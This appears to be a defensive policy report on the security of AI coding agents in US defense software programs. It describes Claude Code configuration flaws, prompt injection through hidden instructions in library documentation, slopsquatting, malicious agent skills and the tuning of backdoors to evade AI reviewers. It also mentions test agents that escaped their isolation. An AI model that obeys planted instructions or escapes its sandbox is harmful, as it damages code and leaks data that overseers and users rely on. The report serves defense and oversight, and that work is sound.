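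An approved tool would have fixed only part of the problem the sources describe. With the same administrative rights and unrestricted internet access, an approved agent could have sent the same passwords to the same website. But the department would have had better logs and a vendor with contractual duties, which would have made the loss easier to investigate.

To test the effect of an approved tool, a program could count requests from its network to commercial AI services for a month before and a month after the tool arrives. If the requests fall only among government employees, the program should check whether its contractors have licenses. If they don't fall at all, the program should ask developers what the approved tool can't do before blocking the other services. Otherwise, some developers may move the code to personal laptops, which the network monitor doesn't cover.

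## Attacks through project files and software packages

An attacker can misuse a coding agent without a developer's login by planting malicious content in a file the agent reads or a package it installs. This works against approved tools as well as personal accounts. The best-documented case again involves Claude Code, but any agent that takes its settings from the project it is working on could have the same weakness.

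### Three flaws in Claude Code

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described three flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer or steal the developer's access key. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products. They published their findings on February 25, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws.

Each flaw involved configuration files that a team keeps in its repository so that everyone's agent behaves the same way. Anyone who could commit to the repository could change these files.

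- **Hooks.** A project's settings can define hooks, which are commands that the agent program runs at fixed points, for instance to tidy the code after each edit. Claude Code asked developers whether they trusted a new folder. If they said yes, it ran the project's hooks without asking again, although it did ask before running commands that the model requested.
- **Outside tools.** The settings could approve connections to outside tools in advance. Starting such a tool means running a command, and Claude Code ran it before the developer could answer the trust question.
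- **The model's address.** The settings could change where Claude Code sent its model calls. The first calls, which included the access key, went out before the developer had answered.

The project settings could start programs and redirect traffic. Developers tend to treat such settings as passive data, so reviewers rarely check them as carefully as code.

TechRadar listed severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the outside-tools flaw and 5.3 for the address flaw. The lower score may understate the risk to a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could give an attacker access to files other developers had uploaded to the same shared area of Anthropic's service.

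Anyone who started an unpatched version of Claude Code in a project with malicious settings was exposed. In *Governing What You Cannot See*, a sponsored article for Coder, Weatherford says the attacker's code ran "the moment a developer opened a compromised project". That is slightly too broad, because the developer had to start Claude Code in the project and, for the hooks flaw, also answer yes to the trust question. The researchers demonstrated the attacks themselves and did not report any victims.

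The malicious settings could come from a public project built as bait, or from a merge request that also contained useful work. They could also come from inside an organization, through a compromised account or a disloyal employee. Attacks from inside matter most for classified work because they need no outside connection.

### What Anthropic fixed

Anthropic fixed the hooks flaw 36 days after Check Point reported it, the outside-tools flaw after 19 days and the address flaw after 61. Claude Code now waits for the developer's approval before it starts a project's tools or makes any model calls.

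The fix for the hooks flaw was mainly a clearer warning. According to Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), the old warning did not properly explain that accepting it allowed files in the folder to execute. Accepting the new warning presumably still lets the hooks run, so it gives little protection to a developer who opens several projects a day and has stopped reading it.

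Three weeks after the disclosure, a related flaw became public. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates it 7.7 out of 10 for severity. According to GitLab, a project's settings could put Claude Code into a mode that skips permission checks, and the question about trusting the project then never appeared. Anthropic fixed this flaw too, but the recurrence suggests a problem with the design, in which a repository helps configure the program that decides whether to trust that repository.

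A Pentagon program would be safer if a repository's files could not set the agent's hooks, outside tools or model address. Administrators could set these in a protected place and configure the agent to ignore a project's own versions. Before approving an agent, an official should ask the vendor whether this is possible and then test it with a harmless hook in a sample project.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

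Anthropic could fix these flaws because they were in the ordinary software around the model. Prompt injection works on the model itself, and nobody has a complete fix for it.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this doesn't work for language models. A model only predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He writes that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

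Developers can make the attack harder by labeling outside text as data or training the model to prioritize its user. Filters for known phrases are less useful because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C advises buyers to be wary of any vendor that claims its product can "stop" prompt injection.

He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may show up in the logs. This is good advice, but it may be less effective if a program uses an open-weight model, as some on isolated networks might. An attacker can download the same model, practice on it in private, and could then succeed on the first attempt the program logs.

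Models can also mistake legitimate messages for attacks. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested a tool that corrects agents when they choose an outdated package. The DeepSeek model suspected that the corrections were a prompt injection in 9 of 30 runs on one type of task, and in one run it insisted that a real version did not exist. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the same corrections without voicing suspicion. The researchers attribute this to Claude Code's built-in instructions to treat messages from hooks as if they came from the user.

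That arrangement makes hooks useful for security checks, but it also makes the hooks flaw more serious. Someone who controls a project's hooks can run commands on the developer's computer and send the model messages that it will treat as the developer's own.

### Protecting the files that steer an agent

An attacker who edits a persona file doesn't have to trick the model, because the model is supposed to follow that file. Code.mil calls such files "attack vectors" and tells teams to check where a file came from each time an agent loads it. A team could do this by having the agent program compare the file's hash with the approved hash and block startup if they differ.

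A harmful change may be one ordinary sentence, so reviewers need to know what to look for. "Skip the integration tests when they are slow" could look like a reasonable preference, but it would let an agent submit code that those tests would reject. Reviewers should also check hooks, tool connections, the model's address and any add-on instructions. Someone other than the author should approve each change.

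David C relays a rule for outside text that the team can't approve line by line: when a model reads someone's material, its permissions should drop to the level that person would have. The author of an open-source library has no rights in a Pentagon repository, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop an agent from editing the team's code after it reads the library's documentation. That would make the agent useless for upgrades.

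A team could instead divide the work between two agents. The first, with no credentials and no CUI, reads the documentation and fills in a short form with the new version number and the names of any changed functions. An ordinary program checks that the form contains nothing else, and the second agent uses the form to edit the code. A hidden instruction could still make the first agent enter a wrong version number, but an attacker would have difficulty passing a longer message to the second agent, which has access to the repository. This is too much trouble to do for every task, but it may be worthwhile where a single agent would otherwise handle CUI and regularly read public websites.

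### How an agent chooses packages

An agent can pick a package from memory, from the project's existing files, or from a registry, a public server where developers download packages. Memory is the least reliable source because it includes nothing published after the model was trained.

Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 small programming tasks that did not mention any package. Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Many of these runs involved GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for build pipelines. No standard command looks up their latest version, and both models relied on memory and chose an outdated version every time. Without those tasks, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither model chose an outdated version of the main Python or JavaScript package in any run, because the usual installation commands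 find the latest release.

The researchers did not test isolated networks, but their results suggest that an agent there will get the newest version on the program's internal mirror if the installation commands point to that mirror. If the commands still point to the public registry, the lookup will fail and the agent may fall back on memory.

Known vulnerabilities are a better measure of a package's risk than whether it is outdated. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compares packages that agents and people introduced in merge requests. About 2.5% of the agents' choices had known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.6% of the people's. The agents' vulnerable packages were also harder to fix, with 37% needing a major upgrade, which can break existing code, to reach a safe version, compared with 13% of the people's.

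Agents may not add new dependencies very often. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 merge requests by agents added one. At that rate, a team whose agents open 30 merge requests a day would see a new dependency every two or three days, so a person could easily examine each one. But *Towards a Benchmark* counted tens of thousands of dependencies that agents had introduced in a related dataset, so a team should measure its own rate before planning around the 1.3% figure.

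### Invented package names

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, register a package under one of them and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

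Attackers do not seem to have registered many invented package names yet. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, someone registered 25, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who took the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

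The models in this test answered without looking anything up, whereas an agent that tries to install a package will notice if it doesn't exist. But this catches only the invented names that nobody has registered, which are harmless. If an attacker has registered the name, the package installs normally. The tool that Sharma and colleagues built has the same limit. It blocks packages that don't exist and outdated versions of those that do, so it would accept the latest release of a malicious package.

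Churilov's results are encouraging for programs that need open-weight models. DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8% of its package names, about the same rate as the closed models, whereas open models averaged about 22% in a 2024 study. But he did not test small or compressed models, which programs might have to use on an isolated network with few chips.

Attackers can steer an agent toward a package of their choice without waiting for the model to make a mistake. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that they can do this with malicious "skills", which are add-on instruction files for agents. A team that screens packages but lets developers install any skill has therefore left an easy way around the screening.

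### Checking the OpenClaw figures

Attackers also used skills in the OpenClaw case, which Weatherford cites as a warning to intelligence agencies. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent whose users share skills through a public site called ClawHub. Weatherford says over 1,100 packages in the repository, or about one in five, were confirmed to be malicious.

He seems to have combined two separate counts. The number matches *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, while the share matches Bitdefender's *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks*. Koi (2026), the security company that first exposed the campaign, and *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, reported lower shares.

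| Source | Skills counted | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiy | All those ever uploaded, as of February 5, 2026 | 1,184 | Not given |
| Bitdefender | An early scan of the site | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, by February 16 | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 2% |

The counts differ partly because the site was growing while its operators were removing malicious skills, and partly because each group used its own criteria for malicious skills. The attack was large, but "one in five" is near the top of the range and comes from one scan of a site that changed daily.

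The share is also a poor guide to how many people were affected. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 malicious skills in Antiy's count, or 90%, and one person with a script can upload hundreds of skills that hardly anyone installs. The figures also don't apply to the registries that supply most programming libraries.

In this case, little prevented an attacker from reaching users. According to Antiy, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. A government program that allows skills should copy the few it needs into its own repository, review them as it would review code, and block the public site.

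### What a curated repository adds

A curated repository, such as the package mirror described earlier, returns an error when an agent requests an invented name, because nobody has approved a package with that name. This protection is lost if the repository is set up to fetch missing packages from the public registry, as some are by default. It would then deliver the attacker's package, which would appear to come from a trusted internal source.

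A refused package request can also cause a problem later. Suppose an agent requests a date library that doesn't exist, and the developer then asks staff to import it. If an attacker registers the name that week, the staff reviewing the request will find a real package with plausible documentation. They should check how old the package is and who else uses it, and ask whether a person or an agent suggested it.

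Sonatype argues that this screening has to be separate from the AI tool, because a model trained months ago has no data on a package published last week. The company counts more than 3,300 new malicious packages every 60 days. It also reports that 64% of the open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 had no severity score from the US government's vulnerability database, so a rule that blocks only "high" and "critical" flaws would let many of them through. These are the company's own figures. The argument for separate screening is still sound, whoever makes the product, because a prompt injection that works on the agent has no effect on a server that checks packages by fixed rules.

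The hardest decision is how quickly the server should admit new releases. Admitting them at once may let in a malicious release before anyone has noticed it, but waiting keeps agents on versions with known flaws. Sharma and colleagues favor always using the latest version. This suits a project that could otherwise go months without updates, but it gives no protection against a legitimate package that an attacker has just taken over. A reasonable compromise is to hold ordinary releases for a week or two and let a person admit urgent security fixes sooner. The check on the agent should then enforce the newest approved version instead of the newest public one.

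The team also has to be able to revoke approval. If researchers find malware in a package six months after it was approved, the team has to remove the package from the server and use SBOMs to find every application that contains it.

### What an air gap changes

An air gap prevents most theft of data over the internet. If malicious settings redirect an agent's model calls on a Secret network, the calls can reach only other machines on that network. The redirect could still expose one program's code to another program's staff, but it won't send an access key to an outsider's server.

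| Attack | Unclassified network with CUI and some internet access | Air-gapped Secret network |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that redirect model calls | Code and keys can leave unless the network rules block the address | Code and keys can reach only servers on the same network |
| A malicious package under an invented name | May install directly from the public registry | Installs only if someone imports it |
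| Instructions hidden in an approved library | The agent may leak data or damage code | The agent may damage code |
| An insider's change to a persona file | Works until someone notices | Works until someone notices |

The third row is the most worrying for classified work. Suppose a Secret planning application needs an open-source mapping library, and the library's documentation contains a sentence telling AI tools to remove an input check. The malware scanner at the transfer point looks for harmful programs, not instructions in text files, so the library passes. An agent then reads the documentation during an upgrade and removes the check from the application. No data has left the network, but the application now accepts input that it should reject.

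Inspectors can reduce this risk by removing anything from outside packages that only an agent would use, such as persona files, agent settings and skills. The program can then supply its own. Inspectors can't remove all the comments and documentation, because developers need them. The program therefore has to limit what the agent can do after reading them, and a person has to notice the missing check in the merge request.

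Data can also leave through approved channels. Code sometimes moves from a Secret network to a lower one, and its test files might contain a secret value that an agent copied there after following a hidden instruction. A reviewer who knows an agent wrote the files should examine the test data as closely as the code.

An air gap also delays security fixes. Anthropic's fixes reached most users through automatic updates, which don't work on an isolated network. If a program imports new agent software every three months, a flaw that the vendor fixes the day after an import stays open for nearly three months. By then the details may be public. Check Point published details of the three flaws it found 59 days after the last one was fixed. An insider could use such details to write malicious settings. Programs should have a faster route for security fixes to the agent, as they do for vulnerability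 data, and should turn off hooks and outside tools when they can't import a fix in time.

Programs also need to verify their isolation. According to Nextgov, the OpenAI test agents that escaped in July 2026 did so through an unknown flaw in an internal package service. On an unclassified network, the package mirror may be the only server that both the agent and the internet can reach, so the team should test it early. On a Secret network, the team should also try to reach other programs' servers from the agent's account.

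## Checking AI-written code before release

Someone has to notice a missing input check before release, whether a hidden instruction led an agent to delete it or the agent never wrote it. DoWI 8430.01 requires review and security testing, but it can't guarantee that reviewers find anything. Several 2026 studies measured how often agents write vulnerable code and how often people and tools catch it. They used open-source and commercial software, so their results may not apply to classified work, where the code may be older, use unusual languages and be absent from every model's training data.

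### How often agents write vulnerable code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent had to rewrite a part that had been removed from a project, ranging from a single function to much of the source code, using a description that did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it resisted a known attack. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25% of tasks.

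Every task came from a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the researchers favored hard cases, so the three-quarters figure can't be applied to agents' code in general. But on these tasks, a team that accepted the code as soon as it worked would have shipped the vulnerability most of the time.

The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, which they avoided in about a third of attempts. They kept software from revealing data it should withhold in under 1% of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that bounds checks are part of writing code carefully, but rules about who may see which data are policy, which the agent can't find in the code. This is a bad sign for classified systems, which depend on such rules. An agent that writes a search page for a Secret database has to be told that one classified program's users may not see another's records.

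Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but barely helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model still scored very low on data exposure. A persona file should therefore include that sentence and spell out the data rules. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. A Qwen model helped write the tasks and was also tested, but it ranked in the middle.

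Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had five models fill in missing code at places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. When that code was unsafe, the share of safe results was 35 percentage points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same weakness.

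The effect was much smaller, about 3 points, when agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated insecure ones. In the C and C++ projects, telling the agents to follow the existing style made the effect worse for all five models, and warning them about bugs in existing code reduced it. A team with an old codebase should therefore be careful with the common instruction to match the project's conventions. The 20 tasks came from only five projects. The researchers tested each result against a single known attack, so code that passed could have had other flaws.

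This research makes the rise in duplicated code more worrying. The Pentagon's Code.mil cites a 2025 report by GitClear, a code analytics company, as showing that duplication increased as organizations adopted AI. Copying code also copies any flaws in it, though duplication isn't itself a vulnerability. Code.mil also says a 2025 report by DORA, a Google research team, confirms that quality depends on how teams design oversight, not on how much they use AI. But DORA relies largely on surveys, which can show that good oversight and good quality occur together but not that one causes the other. Neither report is a good guide to how many vulnerabilities current agents introduce. GitClear's covers GitHub Copilot from 2023 to 2025, when people used it mostly to complete code as they typed.

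It is unclear whether agents write more vulnerabilities than people. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a scanner flagged vulnerabilities in commits written almost entirely by agents at about 3.8 times the rate for human-only commits. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of vulnerability that was reliably more common in agents' merge requests than in people's, and hard-coded passwords were rarer in agents' requests. The results may differ because developers correct some of an agent's mistakes before opening a merge request. Even if agents and people introduced vulnerabilities at the same rate, agents write so much more code that reviewers would have more flaws to find.

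### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and reports problems. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 real changes that people had merged into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a vulnerability, and the rest had failed to fix one. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The models found between 32.5% (MiniMax M3) and 78.1% (Grok 4.6) of the flaws.

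Newer models are clearly better at finding flaws. GPT-6 Sol found 76% of the flaws, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It caught 58 that the older model had missed and overlooked only four that the older model had found. A program that rejected AI review a year ago should test it again.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. One nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release. Four models labeled this a memory leak, and the three GPT models labeled it a logic error. A developer who fixed the reported leak could have closed the report and left the vulnerability in place.

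Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers and was also one of the eight models, though a second judge agreed with 97% of its verdicts. The researchers did not measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that reports a dozen doubtful problems in every change may find more flaws but will use up its readers' time.

A product sold for security review doesn't necessarily find more flaws than the same model without it. The share of flaws found by OpenAI's Codex Security was 8 percentage points lower than the share found by the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, at about five times the cost. Anthropic's Defending Code found a share 8 percentage points higher than its model did alone, at roughly ten times the cost.

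AI reviewers did worse on Airbnb's own code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) covers 40 of the company's merge requests that had introduced vulnerabilities, which outside researchers, hired testers or staff later confirmed. With Airbnb's normal review instructions, GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is of little use now.

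The reasons for failure may last longer. On 12 of the 40 merge requests, Opus 4.7 opened no files before reporting that it had found nothing. Most were tiny changes, such as a new setting or an edit to one parameter, which can easily hide an authorization flaw. A program can check its logs for this and reject any AI review in which the model didn't open the surrounding code.

A classified program could copy Airbnb's method by taking vulnerabilities it has already found and fixed, giving the AI reviewer the code changes that introduced them, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The program can do this inside a Secret network, so nobody has to release the code. A test with 40 cases can show only large differences between models. In Airbnb's results, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 was clear, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 could have been due to chance.

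### Reviewers that share blind spots

Agents can often find flaws in their own code when asked to check it. When Sun and colleagues asked three models whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained bugs, the models identified the vulnerability about 70% of the time. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognized 70 of 89 proven flaws in their own code. But models rarely mention such flaws unless asked. Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 12% of its vulnerable results and GPT-6 Astra in none. A separate review step is therefore worth having even if the same model writes and reviews the code, though it would miss between a fifth and a third of these flaws.

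*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, but acknowledges that a model may overlook the same kinds of flaws it tends to write. To address this, it proposes having several models review each change and using specialized models for security.

Several models together catch more flaws than one model alone, but fewer than their individual scores suggest. In Yang and colleagues' test, each of the three leading models missed 22% to 25% of the flaws. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same flaw only a little over 1% of the time, but they all missed about 10% of the flaws. All eight models in the test missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. Some of these may be hard for any human or machine to find, but Anthropic's more expensive tool found six of them.

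A reviewing model can miss a flaw that the coding model writes, even when the two come from different companies. In three of the Airbnb cases, GPT-5.5 read a file that loaded YAML, a common format for settings, in a way that lets an attacker run code, and it reported nothing. In Wu and colleagues' test, Kimi K3, another company's model, wrote the same flaw into a feature for importing files. If GPT-5.5 had reviewed that code, it might well have missed the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably caught it, so a team should choose its reviewing model by testing it on the mistakes the coding model makes.

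That will be harder on a Secret network, which may have only one suitable model. The team can still ban the unsafe YAML call with a fixed rule, which an ordinary scanner will apply every time.

### What scanners, tests and people miss

Such scanning is usually called static analysis, in which a program searches code for known bad patterns without running it. It is fast and consistent, but it finds only the patterns someone has specified. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers planted 31 defects in five projects, and free scanners together found eight. The comparison with the researchers' own checker wasn't fair, because that checker was given each project's rules. But it does show how much depends on writing those rules, since no scanner comes with one that bars logistics staff from seeing medical records.

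Tests run the code, so they can find faults that no pattern describes, but only in situations that somebody thought to test. When Kimi K3 wrote the unsafe import feature, it also wrote 33 checks. The feature passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four of their security tests.

In *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, Lavelle (2025), a Navy developer, describes using AI to write a flight-planning application of more than 5,000 lines in under four hours. Lavelle needed thirty tests to feel confident in the calculations, where five would have been enough for handwritten code. The test counts are one person's judgment about 2025 models. To check that tests can fail at all, Code.mil suggests mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code and counts how many the tests detect. If the tool changes "more than five failed logins"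 to "more than fifty" and every test still passes, the tests are not checking the limit.

People can notice that a feature shouldn't work the way the ticket describes, but they often don't look. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), participants worked with an AI assistant in 14 coding sessions, and only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that a profile page let any user edit anyone else's account. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns.

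Knowing that AI wrote the code can also distort a reviewer's judgment. In an experiment with 111 students and 14 professionals, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found that people abandoned the security fix they had first chosen when they learned AI had made it, regardless of its technical merit. The Pentagon's draft advice to label AI-written code is still sound, because the label helps a team apply the right checks. But a reviewer choosing between two fixes might do better to see the label only after a first reading.

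AI-written code often receives no outside review. In two large collections of agents' merge requests, 79% and 49% went in without any outside comment or review, according to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026). Many open-source projects have only one maintainer, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a software factory that requires approval. However, even among contributors without special rights in a project, 83% of people's merge requests received an outside review, compared with 64% of agents'.

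An approval also covers only the version the reviewer saw. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, points out that GitHub can cancel an approval when someone changes the code afterward, but only if the team has turned on that protection. A program whose agents push corrections automatically should make sure the protection is on everywhere.

Independent testers, who don't work for the development team, can question the specification itself. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Pentagon needs these testers more as AI speeds up development, because it can already field software faster than it can test it. Automated simulation can help, but people first have to check that the simulation matches reality. The paper cites the F-35 fighter's simulator, which eventually worked well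 but was very hard to make credible. If a team releases software every week and independent testers visit twice a year, most releases will reach users before the testers see them.

| Check | What it does well | What it tends to miss | Deliberate backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Known bad patterns, every time | Broken access rules; anything without a rule | Misses one that uses only normal-looking code |
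| Tests | Wrong results in expected situations | Situations nobody thought of | Misses one that needs a secret trigger |
| AI reviewer | Flaws that span several files | Policies absent from the code; flaws it misdiagnoses | May accept a plausible explanation |
| Colleague | Features that make no sense for the mission | Details in long or frequent changes | May trust the author |
| Independent testers | Failures in realistic use; wrong assumptions | Changes made between tests | Might find one if they look for it |

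The last column is based mostly on reasoning, because the studies above measured accidental flaws. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses where to put it and how to describe the change, and Yang and colleagues cite research showing that a persuasive description can bias an AI reviewer. An insider may also be able to run the program's scanner and AI reviewer and adjust the change until both accept it. The best defenses are ones the insider can't test against beforehand, such as a reviewer chosen at random or a test team that doesn't announce what it will try. Limiting what any one account can change also helps, even when every check fails.

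### How much code can people read?

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million merge requests a month by June 2026. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells developer analytics. In the periods when organizations used AI most, the median time in review was more than five times as long as in the periods when they used it least, and 31% more merge requests were merged without any review. Other things may also have changed in those organizations between the two periods.

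A team can run out of time to review the code that agents write. Suppose, for illustration, that six reviewers each spend 10 hours a week on review and read 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 18,000 lines a week. If agents write 60,000 lines a week and 15% are critical, the reviewers can read all 9,000 critical lines. That leaves time for 9,000 of the 51,000 noncritical lines, or about 18%.

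This team could meet the rule that people must approve critical changes, but it has little room for error. If reviewers sensibly slow down to 150 lines an hour for critical code, that code takes all 60 of their hours and nobody reads the rest. The same happens at the original speed if 30% of the code is critical. The program would need 20 reviewers to read everything.

Real reviews may take longer than the example assumes, because reviewers often have to read a change more than once. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Code.mil warns teams not to assume that skill at reviewing people's code carries over to AI output, and recommends written criteria for everyone.

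The team in the example should use AI reviewers and scanners on all 60,000 lines and have people read a random sample of the noncritical ones. If the human reviewers read 9,000 random lines and find nine serious flaws, the 42,000 lines that nobody read probably contain about 42 more that a person could have found. If that is too many, the team can hire more reviewers or have the agents write less code. Without a random sample, the team would have no good way to estimate how many serious flaws it had missed.

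Hiring is harder for classified work because staff need clearances, and a program on a Secret network can't borrow a reviewer from another team for a busy week unless that person already has access. The program should probably limit how much code its agents write each week based on the number of reviewers it has.

### Project Gatekeeper

The Army is trying to automate much of the checking for software it buys. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). A vendor submits code to an Army platform, which tests it against Army standards in isolated containers, away from operational data. If the code passes, the vendor gets what Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, calls a "green check mark". Chiulli wants this to take minutes, whereas getting an authorization to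 operate (ATO) often takes months.

For now, only vendors with a Defense Department access card can log in. The Army plans to admit others through Login.gov, the government's public login service. This would help small companies that have never worked with the military by letting them test their code before they bid for a contract. It would also let in people the government knows less about, because an access card requires a background check, while a Login.gov account can at most confirm someone's identity.

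Code that passes Gatekeeper's checks moves into an IL5 environment, so Gatekeeper is for unclassified systems. A Secret program could use the results as evidence but would still have to bring the code in through a cross-domain transfer and authorize it there. Even at IL5, passing the checks shouldn't replace the judgment of the official who signs a mission's ATO, because passing certain tests doesn't establish whether a commander should depend on the software to move ammunition.

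Gatekeeper's AI review is still a plan. In October the Army said AI models would strengthen the existing security tools, combine their reports and help decide what to fix first. A month later, Harper (2026) reported in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* that the Army would begin with OpenAI and tools such as Daybreak. Chiulli expected to add AI "into the next quarter", which would be January to March 2027. Other companies' models and open-source ones would probably follow. The Army first wants to work out what AI should check, so that it doesn't pay for AI to repeat what a scanner already does well.

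The studies suggest that a scanner can check for banned functions and known vulnerable libraries. An AI reviewer would add more by tracing whether users can reach data they shouldn't, although the code-writing tests suggest that someone will have to give it the access rules.

Starting with only OpenAI's models is risky because many vendors will have used them to write their code, and a related model may overlook the same flaws. Chiulli also plans to encourage vendors to use their own accounts with AI companies, so that only the vendors can see the logs about their code. This protects trade secrets, but if vendors can also choose the model, some will choose the cheapest or the one that wrote the code. The Army could let vendors practice with any model and then run the final check with one it chooses.

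Fast feedback has a similar drawback. It lets an honest vendor fix a problem in an hour and try again, which is the main benefit of the project, but a dishonest vendor can use it to find out what the pipeline misses. Gatekeeper could keep some of its checks secret and flag accounts that submit many slightly different versions of the same code.

Chiulli is also working with the other services on reciprocity, so that they don't each have to build a system like this. A vendor wouldn't have to repeat the process for the Navy and the Air Force, but a flaw that Gatekeeper missed could reach all three services. David Wright, chief architect of the Army's software center, said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements". The written requirements could stay the same while the software gets less scrutiny, if officials who used to examine it themselves start relying on the check mark.

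Faster approval is probably worth these risks as long as AI review adds to the existing checks. Much of the months-long ATO process is paperwork and waiting, which don't find vulnerabilities, and faster approval lets vendors fix known flaws sooner. The balance would change if a pass from an AI model became a reason to skip human review of critical code or independent testing. Before the Army allows that, it could submit programs with known flaws and a few planted backdoors, count how many Gatekeeper catches with and without AI, and share the results with the other services considering whether to accept its check mark.
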